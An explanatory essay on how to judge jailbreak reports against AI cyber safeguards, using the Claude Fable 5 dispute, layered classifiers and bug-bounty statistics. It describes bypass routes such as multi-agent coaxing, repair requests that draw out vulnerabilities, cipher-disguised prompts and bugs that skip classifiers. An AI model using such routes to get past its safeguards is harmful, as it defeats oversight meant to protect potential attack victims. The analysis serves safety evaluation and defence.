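# Jailbreak Reports and the Measurement of AI Cyber Safeguards

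## What cyber safeguards do and what counts as breaking them

A safeguard is any measure that stops or hinders the use of an AI model for harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, so that it gives help its developer meant to withhold. In cybersecurity, this help might be a piece of ransomware or an exploit, which is code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, put several safeguards around each model, and people regularly report getting past them. Some of these reports come from red-teamers, whom a developer has authorised to attack the safeguards as a test, and others come from outside researchers. How much a report shows about the strength of the safeguards depends on which ones the jailbreak defeated, what the model then did, and what the same person could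 have done without that model.

More capable models have made the question more pressing. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on sale since June 2026, runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected defenders. An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Semafor (*Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*) that the two differ in what the safeguards allow, not in what the model can do.

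### The layers around a model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document on risks and tests that accompanied the generation before Astra, describes a full set of layers.

The layer closest to the model is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, refused 59%. Part of a gap like this can come from the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacking models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so those models do worse on them.

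The next safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are separate automated systems that read the user's request and the model's output. In OpenAI's design, a fast classifier checks only the topic of every conversation, and anything about cybersecurity or biology and chemistry goes on to a closer check. When Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 are triggered, the system sends the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

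With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity instead of its words. As the model generates an answer, they detect patterns that tend to precede harmful content. If such a pattern appears, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the answer stops permanently; otherwise, it resumes. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the patterns differ between models.

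A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, checks the flagged response more closely. It classifies the response using a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. OpenAI found that the classifiers and reasoner together caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber material in a deliberately hard set of examples.

Account enforcement works on a longer timescale. OpenAI's systems look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together. An account that crosses a threshold gets deeper automated review and sometimes human review, and OpenAI may then block more of its requests, restrict it or ban it. OpenAI also trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, so the model refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two users who enter the same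 prompt may therefore face different safeguards.

Trusted access loosens the safeguards for people the developer has vetted. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets users who have verified their identity get help with work such as analysing malware and validating vulnerabilities, though OpenAI still monitors use and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Individual members must switch on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, which is sensible because a stolen account would be valuable. Anthropic has a similar programme, Project Glasswing, and by June 2026 roughly 200 partner organisations were eligible for Mythos-class models through it.

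An attack can get past one of these layers without getting past all of them. In the robustness chapters of both system cards, OpenAI runs the jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers, and says that they measure a single layer. An attack that works in such a test may still trigger a classifier in the product. If it gets past the classifiers too, the attacker may still lose their account after repeating it, and a tester who stops at the first forbidden answer doesn't learn whether that would happen.

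### Which requests a safeguard should stop

Cybersecurity is harder to police than most fields because attackers and defenders do much the same work. A company searching its own code for flaws uses the same skills as an attacker searching that code. A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems with the client's permission, but the prompt usually doesn't mention that permission. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the data company Scale AI, adds that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and that coding is among the most common legitimate uses of AI. A filter that reacts to the subject alone would mostly catch legitimate users. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk material in cybersecurity and 94.8% in biology. This gap is consistent with cyber misuse being harder to detect,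 but it is only suggestive because the two sets of examples differ.

Anthropic responded to the difficulty in July 2026 by publishing four categories of cyber use and the treatment it intends for each.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
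| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Deploying software patches | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

A dual-use capability helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic concedes that even some activities it prohibits, such as evading detection software, are part of defenders' ordinary work. It prohibits them because they help attackers far more than defenders, or because the possible harm is so large. Finding vulnerabilities counts as low-risk if other widely available models can also find them, and high-risk if they can't. The line between the two will therefore move whenever a competitor releases a better model, even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

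No classifier can sort every request correctly, so Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after a government order had led to its suspension, it published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes the model's safety margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin is meant to ensure that most of the classifier's failures involve requests that would have done little damage.

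Developers set this margin and change it over time. Fable 5 launched with a wide margin in biology too. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI, recounts that its writer asked the model what protein is during launch week and was passed to the weaker model. By August, Anthropic had cut its biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In cyber, by contrast, the June change increased blocking. A jailbreak report is therefore evidence about a particular configuration on a particular date, which the model's name alone does not identify.

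### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic uses the safety margin to sort jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request falls inside the safety margin or, at worst, in the ambiguous area next to it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific behaviour that the safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic typically rates these as low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do with them. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. OpenAI similarly defines it as one technique that works on many prohibited requests without a redesign for each, though evaluators differ on how many requests are enough.

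At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor. That may well be right, but Anthropic also sets the safety margin. An outsider who sees only that a normally blocked request went through cannot directly tell whether the jailbreak was harmful. They would have to examine what the answer would let someone do.

A jailbreak can be universal against a model's refusal training and still fail against the full set of safeguard layers, as one of OpenAI's experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that take up to hundreds of tool calls each. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak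 barely reduced its skill. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further defences, it solved none.

The zero applies only to that one attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined the GPT-5.6 safeguards over several rounds, using inside information that ordinary users don't have, and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI worked to fix those specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected that more would be found.

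### What it means for a safeguard to be effective

Anthropic thinks it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, whether someone can break a safeguard is the wrong test of it, since the answer will nearly always be yes, and a useful definition has to be one of degree. The effectiveness of a safeguard is how much less a given attacker, with a given budget, achieves with the safeguarded model than with the same model unguarded. Write *U* for what the attacker achieves with the unguarded model and *S* for what the same attacker achieves with the safeguarded one:

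effectiveness = *U* − *S*

Both *U* and *S* depend on the attacker's skill and budget, which includes money, working time and disposable accounts. A safeguard may almost completely stop a novice with one afternoon but barely hinder a skilled team with three months, so no single number describes its effectiveness. In the CyberGym experiment, *U* was 83.6% and *S* was 10.0%, a difference of 73.6 percentage points, for an attacker who had that one jailbreak and did not look for another.

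For the newest models, there is some evidence on *U* alone. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a trial whose results AISI published in December 2026. The trial used a simulated company network that AISI had hardened and in which it had planted no route for an attack. With their safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the results don't show how likely such an attack is to succeed against a real company. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what *U* would have to measure for most criminals. AISI published no matching trial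 with the safeguards on, so there is no estimate of *S*.

Let *T* be what the same attacker could achieve, on the same budget, with the best tool other than this model, whether that is a weaker AI model, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) or ordinary hacking software. A jailbreak adds to the danger only to the extent that *S* exceeds *T*. Suppose an attacker could complete 80 tasks with the unguarded model, 30 with the safeguarded one and 25 with an open-weight model. The safeguard has taken away 50 tasks, and the remaining jailbreaks let the attacker complete about 5 more than the open-weight model would. If the open-weight model could complete 60, the safeguard would be just as strong, but the attacker would switch to the open-weight model and lose only 20 tasks. In general, the attacker's real loss is *U* minus the larger of *S* and *T*.

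Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw at that time, a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would add nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating scheme from the industry's Frontier Model Forum that includes both comparisons. Its scale for capability gain runs from no better than other tools to roughly as capable as the unguarded model.

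Evidence on *T* is patchy but suggests that the alternatives matter a good deal. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions to find the cost of reliably jailbreaking each into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, whereas the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Oathout and colleagues put 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to a range of models and got violations from the leading open-weight model 44% of the time, against less than 1% for the two best closed ones. But a model that is willing to help may not be able to. In AISI's trial the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, so an attacker whose best alternative was a model of that grade would have had a *T* of zero on that network, and the outcome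 would have depended almost entirely on Astra's safeguards.

Safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers other subjects besides cyber and includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is a rough upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted at the time. The classifier that Anthropic added in June then flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI warns that the checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and some tasks with no apparent connection to security. Oathout and colleagues count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure in its own right. The definition above needs to do the same, because a safeguard that blocked every request containing code would score very well on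 *U* − *S* even though the people it shut out would mostly be defenders.

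## The view that a quick public jailbreak shows the safeguard has failed

Many people who read a jailbreak report conclude that the safeguard failed, without asking what the attacker gained. They also assume that the sooner the jailbreak came after release, the weaker the safeguard was. The security writer Bruce Schneier reacted this way to the first news about Claude Fable 5. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) described the model as the supposedly safe version of Mythos, with guardrails to stop anyone from using it to create cyberattacks, and added that the restriction had lasted only days.

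### The argument from existence

The main argument for this view is that a single working prompt disproves the claim that nobody can get a model to write malware. Failed attempts can't prove that claim, because the next one may succeed, and an attacker needs only one success. ITPro reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty before Fable 5's launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but further testing could still have found one.

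People who hold this view also argue that if a hobbyist can get past a safeguard, more serious attackers can too. Those who publish jailbreaks often work alone, in their spare time, with an ordinary account. A criminal group or an intelligence service has more people, money and accounts, and it can at least copy what the hobbyist posted. It also has good reason to keep its own discoveries secret. If so, public reports understate what attackers can do.

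Jailbreak reports also continue to appear. 0DIN, which sells AI security tools and catalogues known jailbreaks, says that eleven of them worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. It says this happened because attackers can try every published jailbreak technique on a new model. 0DIN considers eleven a minimum because its testing stopped when Anthropic took the model offline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did no better in AISI's tests, though AISI had inside information that a hobbyist would lack.

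How much a jailbreak refutes depends on what the developer claimed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) restates the company's position at launch: the safeguards greatly reduced the likelihood of misuse, no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, and somebody probably would eventually. Anthropic aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to catch the successful ones by monitoring. A narrow jailbreak is consistent with this position, but it contradicts the promise in Schneier's summary, which may well be closer to what most people mean by "safe".

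Admitting that jailbreaks will happen can also count against a developer. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. If the model is dangerous enough without its safeguards, a developer who expects jailbreaks arguably shouldn't release it, however rare or narrow they may be. This argument is harder to answer than the charge of a broken promise, but it needs evidence about what jailbreaks unlocked or could unlock, and the early reports on Fable 5 give little of that.

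### Early reports on Fable 5

In his two-sentence verdict, Schneier gives the time but not how much work the jailbreak took, what the model produced, or whether another model would have produced the same. 0DIN adds a number, but its eleven working jailbreaks could be eleven routes to a usable exploit or eleven ways to get a harmless answer that the safety margin would normally block. 0DIN also sells tools, so a high count is good for its business. The timing is less informative than it looks, because "within hours" may reflect one person's evening of work or, as in 0DIN's case, the stored work of a large community.

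Anthropic publicly answered a third report, from a jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said that a method involving several AI agents had extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. The post included screenshots and what Pliny presented as Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

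Anthropic told SecurityWeek that none of this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to Anthropic, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly every large language model and leaves the separate classifiers in place. Anthropic added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It said it had reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anybody had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

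Pliny and Anthropic disagree partly about what "jailbreak" means. If the screenshots are genuine and show Fable 5's answers, Pliny got past one layer, the model's refusal training. Anthropic reserves the word for something that gets past the classifiers and yields serious help, so the two descriptions could both be accurate. Outsiders cannot easily check what happened, because Anthropic's usage review is private and a screenshot does not prove which model wrote the text. Because of the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, someone who thinks they have beaten Fable 5's safeguards may be reading the weaker model's answer. SecurityWeek does not report whether Pliny was notified of such a switch. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute, since Pliny is known for breaking models and Anthropic was selling this one.

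### From Amazon's report to the export controls

The government intervened after separate work by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service. On Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that people could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it keeps those conversations private.

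The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, to help review the problem. The NSA replied that it believed somebody could strip away Fable 5's guardrails, according to the news report *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). That reply concerns whether the guardrails can be removed, and leaves open how much effort this would take and whether all of them would go or only some.

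Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, but the two sides describe the day differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model.

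The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict what a company may send abroad but also cover giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5, three days after its release.

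The suspension lasted well over two weeks. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw his letter, report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to tell it about any malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement.

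### What the Amazon researchers found

Most of what is publicly known about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from one outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security issues, but it fixed the code when the researchers asked it to. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several manual steps.

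Moussouris thinks the model was working as it should. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view a model that can't help with this is of little use to them. She therefore denies that the researchers bypassed a guardrail. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. The requests were defensive in form, and nothing in them would show whether a defender or an attacker was asking.

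Anthropic's account differs from Moussouris's in one detail. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw, while she mentions only scripts that test patches. These may be the same thing, because a common way to test a patch is to attempt the attack and check that it fails. On a machine without the patch, the attempt would succeed.

Anthropic also does not go as far as Moussouris on whether this was a bypass. During the talks on 12 June, its officials argued that Amazon's findings did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By the end of the month, Anthropic was calling the technique a minor bypass that reached only behaviour within the safety margin. Moussouris is arguing about where the guardrail should be, but Amazon's researchers had shown that a request Anthropic itself meant to block could get through.

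Anthropic bases its claim that the bypass was minor on a comparison with other models. It gave them the tasks from Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. On these tasks, an attacker would have gained nothing from jailbreaking Fable 5 that they couldn't get more easily from another model.

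This is good evidence about the tasks that Amazon's researchers chose, but those tasks may have been easy. A model may have seen the catalogued flaws in training, and the researchers set the difficulty of the planted ones. A test that every model passes can't show which model is strongest. The greater worry is that the same request, applied to well-protected software, could draw out flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capabilities, but its post gives no results on harder targets that would let an outsider confirm this.

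About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that Mythos-class models are very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and weaponising flaws, and that AI had been doing such work at superhuman levels since the previous year. Anthropic disagrees with these supporters. It describes Mythos 5 as more effective at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and says that only the safeguards keep Fable 5 from being as effective. If Anthropic is right about Mythos 5, a jailbreak that went deeper than Amazon's would be serious.

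### The government's case on the record

The government has published much less of its reasoning. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's letter of 12 June mentioned a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. A Chinese group had also reportedly gained access to Mythos already, though Semafor, in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, could not establish which group or how it got in. If worry about foreign access was a major factor, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the order.

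Anonymous officials were more definite. Fortune (2026) reports that they maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities and were not persuaded by Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same. IAPP, citing Politico, reports that they felt Amazon's findings gave them "proof". One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This may explain why the two sides didn't address each other's arguments. Anthropic was comparing what Fable 5 had produced with what other models could produce, while the officials were thinking about the model behind the safeguards.

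Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the export controls would never have happened if Anthropic had acted to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing it as isolated. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also reports a senior official's complaint about the company's reaction. The order is therefore weak evidence of how severe the jailbreak was, since a calmer exchange over the same findings might not have led to an order.

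On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick for the evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, gave a House committee a partial answer. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

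CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic, which writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose bypass had set off the department's order. CAISI does not appear to have published a statement saying so, but that is little evidence either way, because officials had reportedly told it earlier in June to stop making its model evaluations public, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Lutnick's announcement on 30 June did not make CAISI's view any clearer. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes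 or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls.

Almost everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Anthropic had a product offline and had confidentially filed to go public. The administration had been in conflict with the company since Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Moussouris says Anthropic is not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she had spent years negotiating export-control exemptions for defensive security work. The comparison with weaker models is the claim that depends least on trust, because anyone with Amazon's code samples could repeat it.

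### The repair and its cost

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon's researchers had described. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic's own figure covers only one technique, which the company already knew about.

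The classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a rate, so nobody outside the company can weigh them against the benefit. If the blocked technique gave access only to routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, blocking it prevented few attacks. Moussouris had predicted that no meaningful fix was possible and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against her first claim, at least for that exact technique, while the false alarms support her second. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the September successor, lists safeguards among the customer complaints that the new model begins to address.

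Government testers, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, yet Amazon's report showed that a plain request for repairs still got around a refusal that Anthropic had intended. This one example proved that the gap existed and gave the engineers a specific behaviour to train against. But it doesn't support an inference from what hobbyists can do to what states can do, because Amazon's researchers were professionals. By Moussouris's account, they had also tested Mythos, which only selected partners could use at the time.

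Anthropic has since made it easier to report such findings. When Fable 5 returned, the company announced a programme for possible cyber jailbreaks on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon and others.

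## The view that one working jailbreak says little about a safeguard's strength

People who reject Schneier's verdict agree that a working jailbreak proves a gap exists, but they say one success is almost no evidence of how strong the safeguard is. 0DIN makes this argument in its post on Fable 5, saying that a single viral jailbreak is a poorer measure of a model's resilience than the number of jailbreaks that work when someone tries a whole catalogue.

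Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use a hypothetical medical trial to explain the difference between describing a result and drawing an inference from it. In the trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients who took part. To claim that the new treatment is better, a researcher must infer how other patients would fare, which requires knowing whom the trial patients represent and whether survival is the right thing to count. In the same way, "somebody got Fable 5 to answer" describes one event, while "Fable 5's safeguards are weak" is an inference about many attackers and many requests. A public jailbreak report supports that inference less well than a trial would, because it leaves out the attempts that failed.

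### Unreported failures and unknown effort

People who try to jailbreak a model and fail seldom post about it, so the public record consists almost entirely of successes, however strong the safeguard is. Readers who judge by that record will tend to think safeguards are weaker than they are. But criminals tend to keep their successes quiet, which makes safeguards look stronger. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so readers can't simply correct for them.

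Readers also rarely know how many people tried, or for how long. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 2,000 people each attack a new model for one hour on the day of its release. Assume that every hour of work has the same chance of producing a bypass, whoever does it and whatever has happened before. If a bypass takes *m* hours on average and people put in *H* hours altogether, then

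expected number of bypasses = *H* / *m*

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−*H*/*m*)

Here *H* is 2,000. If a bypass takes 500 hours on average, the crowd will find four bypasses on average, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. If it takes 10 hours, the crowd will find 200, and the chance of at least one is almost exactly 100%. The first safeguard is fifty times stronger than the second, yet the crowd is nearly certain to bypass either one on the first day. If someone thought the safeguard was equally likely to be either one, learning that the crowd had bypassed it that day should raise their estimate that it is the weaker one from 50% to 50.5%.

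If only 20 people were trying, a first-day bypass would point clearly to the weaker safeguard, because the weaker one would be bypassed that day about 86% of the time and the stronger one about 4% of the time. Even with 2,000 people, a first-day bypass is evidence against a much stronger safeguard, since one that took 20,000 hours to bypass would survive the day about nine times out of ten. "Broken on the first day" can therefore rule out a very strong safeguard, but how strong depends on how many people were trying, which is seldom in the headline.

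Real attackers don't fit the assumption of a constant, independent chance of success per hour. Many try the same published tricks, so the second hundred people may learn little that the first hundred didn't. Skill also varies widely, and a few experts may find most of the jailbreaks. Both problems make it harder to infer a safeguard's strength from a successful jailbreak, even when the number of hours spent is known.

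### What the attacker received

A jailbroken model may give a wrong answer that looks right, such as exploit code that may not run and that a novice may be unable to repair. Anthropic points out that if a technique produces many outputs and only some work, the attacker still has to supply the expert judgement the model was supposed to replace. A report that counts any answer as a success therefore overstates the harm the safeguard failed to prevent.

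Jailbreaking can make a model's answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and biology, and then broke the refusals. They found widespread losses of accuracy, which they named the jailbreak tax. When Anthropic researchers applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

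But jailbreaks reduce a model's capabilities less as models improve, which weakens this objection for the models that matter most. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on biology and general science questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum thinking time, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack, built with automated search, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Better models lose less partly because many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher, which these models are better at decoding.

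Zhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, whereas a cyberattack usually takes a long series of actions. In a preliminary test on one such task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. In OpenAI's CyberGym experiment, however, the best universal jailbreak from the company's search caused almost no loss of performance on long cybersecurity tasks. The average jailbreak may still degrade the model's work, but a determined attacker will look for one that doesn't. A reader can't tell which kind of jailbreak a report describes unless the model's output was graded.

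Even correct output adds no new capability if other tools offer the same, so a report also needs a comparison with those tools. In the Fable 5 affair, the public has this comparison only because Anthropic later ran Amazon's tasks on other models. A tester could have included one from the start by giving the same tasks to a weaker public model, which takes little extra work once the tasks exist.

### Which system failed, and whether it still does

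A screenshot of a forbidden answer doesn't identify the safeguards that were active, or even the model that answered, as Pliny's dispute with Anthropic showed. A jailbreak may also succeed because of a fault outside the safeguards' design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper on Anthropic's newer classifiers, reports that ordinary software bugs sometimes created effective jailbreaks during testing. If a bug keeps a request from reaching the classifier, the classifier can't block it. Such a jailbreak exposes a real weakness in the product, but it doesn't show how well classifiers work on the requests they receive.

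Models also vary their answers from one run to the next, so a prompt that works once may fail the next fifty times. OpenAI (2026) requires reports of one kind of attack, in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, to reproduce at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this threshold far too high because a terrorist group might need only one success. That argument is good when a single answer contains most of the danger. But a cyberattack may need many answers, and each failure gives the developer another chance to notice. If an attack needs 20 forbidden answers and the jailbreak works half the time, the attacker will have to send about 40 requests, and the safeguards will stop about 20. The attack remains possible, but the blocked requests give account monitoring much more evidence.

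A jailbreak may also have stopped working by the time people read about it. Zhu and colleagues collected most of their 28 techniques from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. When they tried the whole set against Anthropic's latest biology classifier, the strongest attack got through 92% to 100% of the time, and a few others got through more than half the time on at least one model. The rest hardly ever worked, so old reports of them would be poor evidence about the current classifier. But a repair may cover only the exact technique reported, so a reader needs to know whether close variants fail too.

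### When reports do carry information

These faults come from how people usually report jailbreaks, and better records can remove most of them. In February 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels, each with a question on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and held more than 300,000 chats in about a week. Anthropic paid four teams, one of them for passing every level with a universal jailbreak. A headline saying the safeguard was broken within a week would be fair, but it would leave out the number of attempts, which came to about 75,000 chats for each team paid.

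Cunningham and colleagues studied four versions of the classifiers in later bounty campaigns, which again used eight weapons questions. They counted a technique as high-risk if it answered more than five of the questions and each of those answers scored at least half as many marks as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such techniques in 695,000 attempts on the oldest system, or one in about 53,000. On the newest system they found one in about 198,000 attempts, after an estimated 1,736 hours. The campaigns differed in size, and a larger campaign usually produces more finds and an earlier first find, so Cunningham and colleagues rely mainly on the rate per attempt.

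The fall in the rate is encouraging, but one find is too few to measure it precisely. Testers made five finds in 569,000 attempts on the previous system. If the newest system were just as easy to break, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 finds on average, and testers would make one or none nearly half the time. The comparison with the oldest system is also inexact, because Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions after that system's campaign.

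A careful record also covers only the attempts of the people who took part. No bounty participant found a technique that got the second-newest system to answer all eight questions. Expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

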